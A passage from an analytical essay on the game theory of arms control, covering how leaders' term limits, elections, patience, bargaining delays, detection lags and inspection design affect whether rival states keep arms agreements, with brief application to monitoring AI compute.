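However, if a rival punishes only the leader who cheats and forgives her successor, a leader in her final term will cheat at any discount factor, even if she cares about the country's future as much as about her own time in power. She has no future in office to lose, and her country gets a payoff of 5 now and returns to cooperation as soon as she leaves. If the rival would instead punish the whole country permanently, she would need to care only 18% as much about the country's future as about her own time in power to keep cooperating. A rival facing a term-limited president would therefore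 do better to threaten the whole country with punishment.

The drawback is much smaller for a leader who can run for re-election. If office is worth 10 per term and her discount factor is 0.85 per term, she needs only about a 20% chance of winning each election for the threat to work.

McGillivray and Smith support their theory with historical cases. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to the new government, although his son Abdullah seemed unlikely to make substantial changes. The case fits the idea that successors get a clean slate, but it also shows how long the punishment can last when citizens can't easily remove a ruler.

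Good examples of voters dismissing a leader for cheating are harder to find. McGillivray and Smith expect this, because leaders who fear dismissal will rarely cheat. They tentatively suggest John Major, the British prime minister who took the pound out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992. Support for the Conservatives fell by about 15 percentage points and stayed low, even though the economy did well. But currency markets had forced Britain out, and voters may have been punishing incompetence more than a broken commitment.

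### Evidence on war and cooperation

Conconi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to war. They start from Immanuel Kant's argument that people who would lose their lives and property in a war will be slow to start one. Leaders in their model take into account only part of the losses from fighting, and they benefit from holding office. Voters are more likely to re-elect a leader who has kept the peace. The benefit of holding office doesn't affect the decisions of autocrats, who stay in power whether or not they fight, or of leaders in their final term, who have to leave regardless.

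If voters always re-elect peaceful leaders and always dismiss aggressors, the critical discount factor for an elected leader is

(T − R) / (T − P + Z).

The threshold for autocrats and final-term leaders is the ordinary (T − R) / (T − P). Peace requires both leaders to cooperate, so the higher of their two thresholds applies to the pair. The table shows the thresholds for Z = 4 in the running example, alongside the chances of a militarized dispute between two countries in a given year, which Conconi and colleagues estimated from their data for 1816 to 2001. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

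| Pair of countries | Critical discount factor | Estimated chance of a dispute per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Two autocracies** | 0.50 | 0.57% |
| **A democracy and an autocracy** | 0.50 | 0.63% |
| **Two democracies, no term limits** | 0.25 | 0.16% |
| **Two democracies, at least one leader in a final term** | 0.50 | 0.53% |
| **Two democracies, at least one leader in the first of two terms** | In between | 0.24% |

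The estimates follow the predicted order closely, and the difference between 0.53% and 0.57% is well within the statistical error. They adjust for the military balance, alliances, distance, shared borders, whether a major power is involved and the year, but not for trade or wealth, which could explain part of the gap between pairs of democracies and other pairs.

Conconi and colleagues cite two other studies that support this view. Zeigler and coauthors studied 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000 and found that leaders who could not stand again were more likely to initiate conflicts. Haynes found that threats by final-term presidents were less effective because their targets were more likely to resist. Under an arms control agreement, such a president may have trouble deterring violations by the other side, as well as having less reason to avoid them herself.

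Conconi and colleagues also let the temptation to attack vary from year to year. Suppose δ is 0.6, Z is 4 and unusually large temptations are rare. Two autocrats then keep the peace in any year when the payoff for attacking is no more than 6, while two elected leaders keep it when the payoff is no more than 12. By the same logic, an arms agreement between democracies could survive a technical surprise that would end one between autocracies.

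But the model assumes that voters punish aggression, which is more plausible for war than for arms buildups. War kills citizens and costs them money. Building weapons also costs them money, but it creates jobs and may make many voters feel safer.

Broader statistical evidence covers cooperation in general. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), Brett Ashley Leeds used a prisoner's dilemma to argue that states cooperate better when their leaders lose more by breaking agreements. According to McGillivray and Smith, her tests on a large sample supported the prediction that pairs of democracies cooperate more than other pairs. They acknowledge that such results fit their own theory no better than they fit rival explanations. Democracies have also often been allies with a common enemy, so they have had reasons to cooperate that have little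 to do with elections.

Evidence that relations recover when a leader who broke an agreement leaves office would distinguish McGillivray and Smith's theory from one in which the other side punishes countries as a whole. If whole countries were punished, a change of leader would make no difference.

### Parties, legislatures and officials

Elected leaders belong to organizations that outlast them. Game theorists showed in the early 1990s that the folk theorem also holds for organizations whose members come and go, as long as the members are patient and overlap for long enough. Older members always have younger colleagues who can reward or punish them.

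In *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, Alesina and Spear (1987) describe a political party as a series of candidates with short careers. A president in her last term may want policies that hurt the party's later candidates. In the model, those candidates can compensate her for putting the party's interests first.

In the running example, a final-term leader who cares only about her own time in office gains 2 points by cheating. If she cheated, a party that values payoffs only when it is in power, and expects to govern half the time, would lose about 5.6 points over later terms. So the party could offer her something worth a little over 2 points if she keeps the agreement, such as a good job or a place of honor, and still be better off.

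*Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?* reports a laboratory test of such rewards. Significantly more subjects contributed to the group in their final period when others could give them a prize on leaving. But the subjects were not using the trigger strategies that the theory relies on. They seem more likely to have been returning a favor, or to have taken the prize as a cue to cooperate, so the result is weak support for the theory.

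A country's political parties also have to trust each other. If each government abandons its predecessor's agreements, a rival state gains little by making one. Astorga (2001), in *The Dictator and the Parties*, studies a similar problem in countries that depend on exporting a commodity, where two opportunistic parties alternate in power. Reciprocity between the parties can sustain cooperation if the discount factor and the chance of re-election are suitable, but a low chance of re-election undermines it. Two parties could protect each other's arms agreements in the same way, provided each expects to govern again soon enough to benefit.

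Legislatures change more gradually than presidencies. Only about a third of US senators face election at a time, so most of those who approve a treaty will still be in office after the next election. *Agenda Setting Power in Organizations With Overlapping Generations of Players* analyzes organizations such as the Senate, where a member's past performance determines how long she stays. A senator who expects to answer for a treaty over several terms has more reason to care how it turns out than a president in her last year.

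A legislature can also make an agreement harder to undo. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone who must consent to a change of policy. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* sets out the standard view that countries with more veto players can commit themselves more firmly but adapt less easily. Veto players protect an arms agreement only if breaking it requires their consent, and a president who can withdraw alone or fund a secret program doesn't need their consent.

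Permanent officials often have longer horizons than either. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.96 a year, an official who has a 95% chance of staying in post each year has an effective discount factor of 0.69 over four years, compared with 0.42 for the leader with an even chance of re-election. If officials could decide on restraint by themselves, they would easily meet the threshold of 0.5.

Patient officials won't necessarily choose restraint, though. The staff of a weapons laboratory may expect to work there for decades, and an arms race brings them budgets and promotion. They may prefer that both sides build weapons rather than both hold back, in which case the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Officials can also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. McGillivray and Smith avoid this difficulty by assuming one identifiable leader makes every decision.

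### What an autocrat's horizon depends on

In the optimistic models, elections play a limited role when a democracy competes with an autocracy, as the United States does with China. If one leader is safe from dismissal, the threshold for the pair is the ordinary 0.5, however accountable the other leader is. Elections make the democracy a more reliable partner, but whether the agreement lasts then depends on the autocrat.

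Conconi and colleagues assume that autocrats never lose office, and add that a fixed risk of losing it wouldn't change their results, as long as the risk is the same whether or not the autocrat keeps agreements. But their autocrats care about their country even after losing power. For a ruler who cares only about his own time in power, even a fixed risk shortens the horizon. If he has a 95% chance of surviving each year, his effective discount factor over four years is 0.69, the same as the permanent official's. If coups are common and the chance is 80%, the factor is 0.35, lower than the elected leader's 0.42. An autocrat who expects to hand power to a son or a long-lived ruling party has more reason to protect later payoffs.

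Autocrats, like elected leaders, depend on supporters to stay in power, according to a theory by Bueno de Mesquita and coauthors that Conconi and colleagues outline. In a democracy, a leader has to satisfy a large group, which suffers when foreign policy fails. An autocrat needs only a small group and can keep it loyal with private benefits, so he can survive failures that would end an elected leader's career. If the group includes generals who want new weapons, keeping an arms agreement might be more dangerous for him than breaking it.

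Foreign punishment may even help an autocrat. McGillivray and Smith mention Robert Pape's argument that international anger often raises the ruler's standing at home. They suspect that the public shows of support are a sign that he has to work harder to stay in power, but they agree that such rulers usually survive.

### What voters have to notice

Elections can deter cheating only if voters learn of it and hold it against the leader. The evidence on disaster spending gives reason to doubt that they would, because voters gave no detectable credit for prevention. Governments also try to hide arms violations, and foreign intelligence services may know more about them than the country's own citizens do.

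One reply is that voters need much less information than this suggests. In McGillivray and Smith's model, voters only have to see that cooperation has ended and believe that a new leader would restore it. They don't need to disapprove of the violation, and the other side can tell them about it. In an essay published by the Hoover Institution, Smith argued that American policy often failed to make clear that the punishment would end when the leader left office. Citizens who don't know this have less reason to remove her.

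This reply is more convincing for economic sanctions than for arms. A government can lift sanctions the day a new leader takes office, but any missiles it built in response to a violation will still be there, and so will whatever the cheating country built. Voters may also rally behind a leader when a rival starts arming, whoever broke the agreement first.

Another reply is that a small electoral penalty can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose the leader with an even chance of re-election, who counts only payoffs in office, values office itself at 10 a term. Against a rival playing the grim trigger, she keeps the agreement if cheating would cut her chance at the next election from 50% to 46%. In a close race, only a few voters would have to change their minds to produce that drop.

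However, voters who can't see what a leader did may punish the wrong people. *Political Distortions and Endogenous Turnover* (Ales, Maziero and Yared, 2012) models citizens who control politicians by threatening to remove them. In the model, politicians never lose office if citizens have perfect information. When politicians can hide what they do, even an incumbent in her first period must face some risk of removal, to discourage hidden abuses.

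Such mistakes weaken the incentive to keep an agreement, since a leader who expects to lose office anyway gains little by keeping it. Even if voters dismiss every leader who cheats, the leader described at the start of this section, who gets no extra benefit from office, holds back only if voters re-elect restrained leaders at least 47% of the time.

Voters might also reward cheating. Conconi and colleagues found that when voters judge leaders by results, an attack brings an electoral boost as well as its direct gains. The later political damage from a long conflict can still outweigh the boost and deter the leader. If a leader cheats on an arms agreement, that damage may take years to appear, and it won't appear at all if the rival never discovers the violation.

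## The case that patience can make agreement harder

Fearon argues that patience can make rivals slower to choose an agreement, which they must do before they can keep one. He challenges an assumption shared by optimists and pessimists, who disagree about what elections do to a leader's incentives but both expect cooperation to get easier the more she values the future. Some economists go further than Fearon, arguing that patient rivals have more reason to arm and even to fight.

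### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma using grim trigger strategies, and the deal they chose sets the payoffs for mutual restraint.

Suppose the running example's payoffs are yearly and two treaties are available. One gives the first state 4 and the second state 2, and the other does the reverse. Until the states agree on a treaty, both build and each gets 1. A state that breaks a treaty gets 5 until its rival responds.

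The state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. Its critical discount factor is (5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = 0.75, compared with 0.5 under a treaty that gave each side 3. If the detection lag is one year, two equally patient states can enforce either treaty if they discount at no more than about 29% a year. In this phase, patience has its usual effect of making cooperation easier.

In the bargaining phase, each state waits for the other to give in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. A state gets 1 point a year while it waits and 2 a year once it gives in, so it loses 1 point for each year it waits. But if its rival gives in first, the state gets 4 a year instead of 2, and those 2 extra points a year are worth 2/r today.

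In an equilibrium with delay, waiting and giving in must be equally attractive, or a state would do one of them for certain. If h is the yearly rate at which the rival gives in, this means

h × 2/r = 1, so h = r/2.

Both states give in at this rate, so the standoff ends at a combined rate of r and lasts 1/r years on average.

| Discount rate per year | δ for a one-year detection lag | Can the states enforce a treaty? | Average wait | Chance of no treaty after four years |
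|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 0.670 | No | No serious bargaining | 100% |
| **20%** | 0.819 | Yes | 5 years | 45% |
| **10%** | 0.905 | Yes | 10 years | 67% |
| **3%** | 0.970 | Yes | 33 years | 89% |

Patient states wait longer because better terms are worth more to them, while another year of delay still loses them only 1 point. By their own reckoning, they lose no more than impatient states do, because the standoff wastes half the value of an immediate agreement at any discount rate low enough for a treaty to hold. But anyone worried about the weapons will care a great deal that the patient states build them for 33 years and the less patient ones for only five.

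The delay is much shorter when the two deals are similar or the arms race is expensive. In Fearon's example, states discount at 10% a year and the better terms are worth a fifth of the yearly cost of having no deal. With these values, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. This figure is for the slowest equilibrium; in others, one side is more likely to give in immediately.

Fearon finds the same pattern when neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal. The state that loses less holds out longer and gets the better terms. If those terms are worth 1 a year and the discount rate is 10%, then in his equilibrium a state that loses 1.5 a year without a deal holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.2 a year holds out for about eleven.

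As the top row of the table shows, states that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Scholars who study only real negotiations will therefore find a lot of hard bargaining and little fear of cheating, even if that fear kept many other talks from starting.

Fearon counts elections and unstable governments among the reasons states discount the future. In his model, a short political horizon therefore makes a treaty harder to keep but quicker to reach. Deadlines can also speed up talks. The key concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired.

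The obvious objection is that the states could compromise on a treaty giving each side 3. Both would prefer this to the standoff, which is worth no more to either than accepting 2 immediately. In standard bargaining models where states can propose any split and know each other's payoffs, they agree at once however patient they are. When they are unsure of each other's payoffs, there are multiple equilibria. As the states lose less by waiting, delay disappears in some equilibria and grows without limit in others. Fearon acknowledges this, but points out that governments often find it hard to put together new offers because ministries and interest groups have to accept each one.

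### The early Cold War

Fearon's main case is the American-Soviet arms competition of the 1950s and 1960s. Both governments expected to face each other for a long time, and neither showed much concern that the other was too impatient to keep a deal. Yet they kept building weapons, when by the usual argument they should have worked hard to make inspection possible and then limited their arms.

According to Fearon, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to give in first. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He argued that this gave the United States "its maximum bargaining power", which it should not give up without getting much in return.

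A rival explanation is that neither side could check what the other was doing. The Soviets refused on-site inspections, and American administrations said this made disarmament proposals unenforceable. Fearon accepts that inspection mattered. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered tests that each side could easily detect, and reconnaissance satellites made possible the talks that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972.

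But he doesn't think it was the main obstacle. Dulles supported the 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for aerial inspection to deflect public pressure for arms control, not to secure deeper agreements. Even after satellites had largely solved the inspection problem, the SALT negotiators struggled over the number and location of anti-missile systems and over which missiles to count.

The Dulles memo is good evidence that at least one leader thought in terms of holding out, but much weaker evidence that patience caused the delay, because the case includes no pair of less patient rivals for comparison. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon uses, concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any deal they could realistically get. If so, the two sides had no mutually acceptable treaty to bargain over. Fearon answers that Eisenhower and Dulles,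 at least, were waiting for a better deal.

For a broader test, Fearon compares agreements by how long states expect them to last. Territorial settlements usually last a long time, and disputes over territory, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, can remain unresolved for decades. Governments agree much faster on short-lived measures, such as joint intervention in currency markets. The pattern fits his theory, but territory also tends to matter more than a currency intervention, which could by itself explain the delay. He calls expected duration a rough measure and says discount rates are hard to compare across cases.

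### When one side is less patient

The two states in the standoff were equally patient, but patience can differ between rivals. Suppose the leader with an even chance of re-election, whose effective discount factor is 0.42 per four-year term, faces a ruler with a factor of 0.85. If they split the 6 available points equally, she cheats. A state will keep to a treaty if its payoff is at least 5 − 4δ, where δ is its discount factor, so she needs at least 3.3 points and the ruler needs only 1.6. Any treaty that gives her between 3.3 and 4.4 points, and the ruler the rest, will therefore last.

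Now suppose that only the two unequal treaties are available. She would break the one that gives her 2, so the ruler gains nothing by holding out for it, and in Fearon's model he immediately accepts the other. She gets better terms and a faster agreement because she is impatient.

Blaydes (2004), in *Rewarding Impatience*, uses a simple version of Fearon's model to show that impatience can strengthen a state's bargaining position, and applies it to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The result holds only if the gains from cooperation can be divided unequally and the rival believes the impatience is real. Any government would have a reason to exaggerate its impatience.

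Which side gains may also depend on what the states are bargaining over. Barkin (2004), in *Time horizons and multilateral enforcement in international cooperation*, argues that less patient states have the advantage when the good is rival, meaning that one state's use leaves less for the others. With fish stocks, for example, an impatient state can credibly threaten to catch the fish now, and patient states lose the most if it does. Barkin argues that more patient states have the advantage when the good is nonrival.

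Arms agreements involve both kinds of good. Military advantage is rival, because one side's gain is the other's loss, while a lower risk of accidental war benefits everyone. If Barkin is right, a government with a short horizon should do better in talks about the balance of warheads than in talks about preventing accidents.

Barkin adds that states can't use retaliation in kind to enforce a multilateral agreement if nobody can be excluded from its benefits. For example, a state that retaliated against one violator by making accidental war more likely would also endanger the states that had kept the agreement.

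### Arms as an investment

So far the gain from cheating has been temporary. Some military advantages last longer, and a lead in AI might be one of them. Suppose that cheating has a probability q of producing a permanent lead worth 5 a year. Otherwise the rival catches up and both get 1. The cheat's average payoff in later years is 1 + 4q, so the critical discount factor is

(5 − 3) / (5 − (1 + 4q)) = 0.5 / (1 − q).

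If the chance of a permanent lead is 25%, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At 40% it is 0.83, and at 50% no amount of patience is enough. Above 50%, patience makes building more attractive. At 60%, for example, building is worth 2.4 points more than restraint when δ = 0.5 and 5.6 points more when δ = 0.9.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, reach a similar conclusion from a two-period model. Each side divides its resources between production and arms, and the better-armed side takes a larger share of what the two produce. A larger share in the first period gives a side more resources in the second, so arming early helps it in both periods. The more the two sides value the second period, the more resources they waste on arms. They also waste more when resources grow faster and when fighting is more effective.

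Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) extend the argument to war in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. In the short run, both sides do better by settling than by fighting. But settling gives up the chance of a permanent advantage over the rival, whose benefits can compound over time. So two well-informed states can choose war without either making a mistake.

Patient rivals don't always fight, however. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly decide how to divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack. He identifies conditions under which neither ever attacks. Peace in this model still depends on military spending, and deterring a patient state should take more arms because it would give more weight to the future gains from conquest.

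### A laboratory test

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, used 72 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, to test the argument that patience can make war more likely. In their model, two rivals compete for a prize in every period. If they settle, they divide the prize but must keep paying for arms. If they fight, they destroy part of the prize once, and the winner eliminates the loser and from then on takes the whole prize without needing arms.

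In the experiment, the prize was 100 points a round, each player spent 30 points on arms, and a fight destroyed 30 points. By fighting, the pair lost 30 points once but saved the 60 they would have spent on arms in every later round. If p is the probability of another round, fighting is better on average when 60p / (1 − p) > 30, which is true when p is above one third.

Each pair made one decision, and neutral wording hid the military meaning. If both players chose "split", each got 20 points a round. If either chose "flip", the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that.

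| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Subjects who chose to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| **0.5** | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| **0.75** | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Subjects were far more willing to fight when the game could continue, but they responded much less to how likely it was to continue. When the probability of continuing rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the expected gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75, but the share choosing to fight barely changed. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that risk aversion may explain part of this. About 54% of subjects individually fitted the prediction, fighting more often at both 0.5 and 0.75 than at zero.

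The experimenters fixed the cost of arms, but real rivals choose how much to spend. When McBride and Skaperdas let players in their model choose, patience also raises arms spending. If a fight destroys half the prize, raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles arms spending.

### Rising rivals

The rivals in the experiment were evenly matched. When one state is declining, patience can also make it more willing to fight, because it cares more about the day when the rising state can dictate terms. McBride and Skaperdas note that such models require some limit on the payments that could buy peace.

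The political scientist David Edelstein argues that, historically, leaders with short horizons have often cooperated with rising rivals. A leader who thinks only a few years ahead can enjoy the benefits of cooperation now and leave the danger to her successors. A more patient leader might try to hold the rival back while she still can.

It is hard to show from historical cases that short horizons caused the cooperation. Leaders may have cooperated because they expected the rising state to be friendly, or because confronting it would have been too expensive. Edelstein's claim is also about relations between rivals in general, and a government can trade with a rising state while both build weapons.

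### Where retaliation still works

Defenders of the folk theorem can accept all these results, because each depends on changing a condition the theorem needs. McBride and Skaperdas say that their finding contrasts with the theorem but doesn't contradict it. In their model, a defeated state can't retaliate, because it no longer exists. They also look for equilibria in which strategies depend only on the current situation, which rules out the grim trigger. Their subjects had no way to disarm together and punish a violation later.

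When players can retaliate, a longer future makes them more cooperative, as Dal Bó found in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* with the same three continuation probabilities.

The case for war also depends on war doing little damage. With the experiment's prize and arms costs, and one round a year, rivals who discount at 3% a year would settle if a war destroyed about twenty times the yearly prize, which a nuclear war could easily do. Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Costs of Conflict*, argue that cooperation is more likely if the damage from fighting depends on how heavily the two sides have armed. Patient rivals, who arm more, would then also suffer more damage in a fight.

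Trade can weaken the investment argument as well. Hausken (2008) models two rivals who can trade as well as raid each other in *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future*, which reverses some of Skaperdas and Syropoulos's results. As the future becomes more important, the rivals raid less in the first period relative to the second. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022) find that larger gains from trade can reduce arming, depending on how destructive war is, how patient the states are and how evenly resources are divided at the start.

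None of these replies rules out a permanent lead that a state gains without a war. Whether patience helps then depends on how quickly the rival can respond. If a weapons program takes ten years to produce a decisive advantage and the rival notices after one year, the rival has nine years to catch up. The chance of a permanent lead is then small, and the critical discount factor stays close to 0.5. If the advantage is already permanent when the rival notices, the threat of retaliation has no deterrent effect, however patient the two governments are.

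## The case that monitoring and treaty design matter more than patience

The leader with an even chance of re-election breaks an agreement if her rival needs four years to respond and keeps it if the rival needs three, though she is equally patient in both cases. On a fourth view of arms competition, the main lesson of the repeated game is that cooperation depends less on how much governments value the future than on how soon each side can catch the other cheating and on what the treaty says.

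### Slow detection and impatience

Suppose a violation goes unpunished for k periods. The cheat gets T in each of them and P in every later period, so cheating is worth

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

Lasting restraint is still worth R / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T − δᵏ(T − P), which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the familiar critical discount factor, but now δᵏ has to reach it instead of δ.

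The leader's ordinary discount factor is 0.96 a year. If her risk of losing office is spread evenly over four years, she has an 84% chance of staying in office each year, which lowers her effective discount factor, δ, to 0.96 × 0.84 ≈ 0.81. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she holds back if δᵏ is at least 0.5, where k is the number of years the rival takes to respond. If the rival takes three years, δᵏ is 0.53 and she holds back, but if it takes four, δᵏ is 0.42 and she builds.

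Since δ = e^(−r × period length), δᵏ depends only on the discount rate multiplied by the lag. Halving the lag therefore does as much for an agreement as halving the discount rate. The longest lag that an agreement can survive is:

| Discount rate per year | Cheating pays 5 | Cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 23 years | 9.6 years |
| **10%** | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
| **21% (the leader above)** | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
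| **50%** | 1.4 years | 7 months |

Negotiators can't do much about a president's patience, but they can often do something about the lag.

Inspectors may also miss a violation. Suppose they have a fixed chance of finding it each year, and the rival responds the year after they do. With the usual payoffs, a leader gains nothing by cheating if that chance is at least (1 − δ) / δ, which is 24% for this leader. At 24%, a violation lasts about four years on average, longer than the 3.2 years in the table. The inspections still deter her because she might be caught early, and an impatient leader gives early losses the most weight. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contains a more general result with both a discount factor and detection probabilities, and applies it to labor markets and AI governance, but doesn't measure either quantity.

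Delays in learning of a betrayal can undermine cooperation in a game that ends, even if the players value future payoffs as much as present ones. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025), two players face a prisoner's dilemma in a fixed number of places, and news of a betrayal takes time to travel. When the news travels more slowly, fewer places remain in which to punish the betrayer.

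The lag also includes the time a government takes to respond after an intelligence agency spots the violation. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, complains that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations and keeps to agreements long after the other side has stopped. If detection takes one year and the decision to respond takes three, the lag k is four years, and better satellites would shorten only the detection time.

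### What inspectors learn

Governments could detect cheating sooner by opening their bases and factories to each other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom do because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches. Let λ be the chance that one period's effort produces the new weapon, and τ the chance that the watching state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from having a deal, G is what the arming state gains from having the weapon rather than being punished, and c is the cost of the effort. When the states rely on spies and satellites alone, a deal is possible if

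δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating ends the deal. If λ is 10%, raising τ from 10% to 50% raises that chance from 19% to 55%. The discount factor appears on both sides because the prize and the punishment both come in the future, although S and G also depend on it.

This inequality gives the lowest level of monitoring that will deter cheating. Inspections can provide it, but they also improve the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Above some level of openness, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than that.

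Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. A state that cheats and is seen at once does no better than it would without a deal. The lag k is then zero, and since δ⁰ = 1, any discount factor is enough. However, the model assumes periods short enough for the watching state to react quickly, and this assumption partly builds in the conclusion that patience matters little.

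Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three rivalries, including the one between the United States and Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programs had stopped, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals to grant access as evidence of hidden weapons, and war followed in 2003.

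Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Armies could call up conscripts, and factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so France insisted on inspections for any limits on these forces. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

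The Cold War provides two comparisons in which the rivals stayed the same. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once satellites could count the missiles. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for instance, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

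These comparisons are the best evidence for the theory, although other things changed too. The Soviet Union had a new leader by the second round of missile talks, and he may have wanted a treaty for reasons unrelated to inspection. Fearon, who studied the early Cold War, considers inspection less important than holding out for better terms. Coe and Vaynman calculate that their three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't mean that fear of inspection caused all of it. They also don't compare patient governments with impatient ones, so their cases show that monitoring matters but don't rule out a role for patience.

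Elected governments may have an advantage because they are easier to monitor. Outsiders can watch an open society without sending inspectors, so two open rivals should find it easier to make a deal. Countries with competitive elections usually have a freer press, which shortens the time it takes to detect violations by their own governments. That could make up for some of their leaders' impatience, but it doesn't help expose cheating by a closed rival.

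Monitoring AI raises the same problem. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how civilian uses of a technology complicate arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on that work to place the computing clusters that train AI models between missile silos, which are easy to see and distinguish, and biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or weapons. These clusters are large and use a lot of power, but the records that would show whether a training run had broken a limit might also show how fast a country could mobilize its computing power and which sites do secret work.

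Better analysis tools help inspectors find violations, but they also help spies draw conclusions from the same records. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that reveal compliance and as little else as possible, though he thinks it hasn't been proven that they would work against a determined state. He adds that detection comes too late once a model has been trained and copied, so the delay before detection must be shorter than the training run.

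### Terms that require less patience

Most of the tools available to treaty negotiators change one of the payoffs or the lag. The table starts from a treaty with a four-year lag, which requires an annual discount factor of at least 0.84. The leader's is 0.81, but any one of the changes in the table would lower the requirement enough for her to meet it.

| Change to the treaty | What it changes | Annual discount factor required |
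|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 0.84 |
| **More frequent inspection** | k falls from four years to two | 0.71 |
| **Disarming in four equal steps** | T is lower at each step | 0.74 |
| **A yearly benefit until cheating is discovered** | R rises from 3 to 4, T from 5 to 6 | 0.80 |
| **Sanctions as well as an arms race** | P falls from 1 to 0 | 0.80 |

Frequent inspection helps most here. Vaynman notes in *Enemies in Agreement* that more intrusive monitoring makes detection faster and more likely. But it also brings the security risks that she and Coe describe, while the other devices don't require either side to reveal more.

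Small steps work because each side waits for proof that the other has taken one before taking the next. If the payoffs change evenly with the cuts, a state that skips the first of four steps gains half a point a year, instead of the 2 it would gain by skipping a single full cut, and loses the benefit of the later steps. With a four-year lag, however, the last cuts begin only after 12 years. The protection lasts only if rebuilding is as slow as dismantling. A state that could rebuild everything at once would again get 5 by cheating, which is a reason to close the factories as well as scrap the weapons.

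Early benefits, such as trade or technical help, reward restraint while the leader who agreed to it is still in office. They work better if they depend on proof of compliance. If a state couldn't collect the extra point while cheating, the payoff from cheating (T) would stay at 5 and the requirement would fall to 0.71.

A fixed duration makes a treaty easier to reach but can make it harder to keep. By Fearon's logic, rivals have less reason to hold out for better terms if the terms last only five years. But a treaty that is certain to end could unravel from its last year, like any game with a known final round. The hope of renewal prevents this. When the rival takes one year to respond to cheating, the leader keeps a five-year treaty to the end if she sees at least a 32% chance of renewal each time it expires. Whoever is in office at that point decides whether to renew. CSBA's *Future of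 Arms Control In Its Past* describes the five-year extension of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, as one of the Biden administration's first acts in national security.

Requiring notice of withdrawal lowers the payoff for leaving a treaty openly. If a state must give a year's notice, its rival can prepare, and both start building at the same time. The state that leaves gets the payoff for mutual restraint (R) during the notice period and the payoff for mutual arming (P) afterwards, but never the higher payoff for arming alone (T). A notice requirement does not prevent secret cheating, and it protects the rival only if inspections continue until the notice period ends.

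### Binding the next government

All these devices make it easier for a government to restrain itself. A government may also want a treaty because it doesn't trust its successors. In Harstad and Kessler's environmental model, for example, present-biased governments sign treaties that take effect under later governments.

Without present bias, at most three countries join a treaty in this model. Up to eight join when there is present bias (β = 0.75) and each unit of pollution does a tenth as much damage in any one foreign country as at home. Each would also accept a fixed pledge to cut up to 67% more pollution than it otherwise would, even if no other country did more in return.

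Harstad and Kessler note that the same reasoning applies to a "green" government that expects a less green successor. A dovish president who expects a hawkish successor is in a similar position. She could try to bind him through domestic law, but he could change the law and start afresh without asking anyone, whereas he would need foreign governments to forgive him if he broke a treaty.

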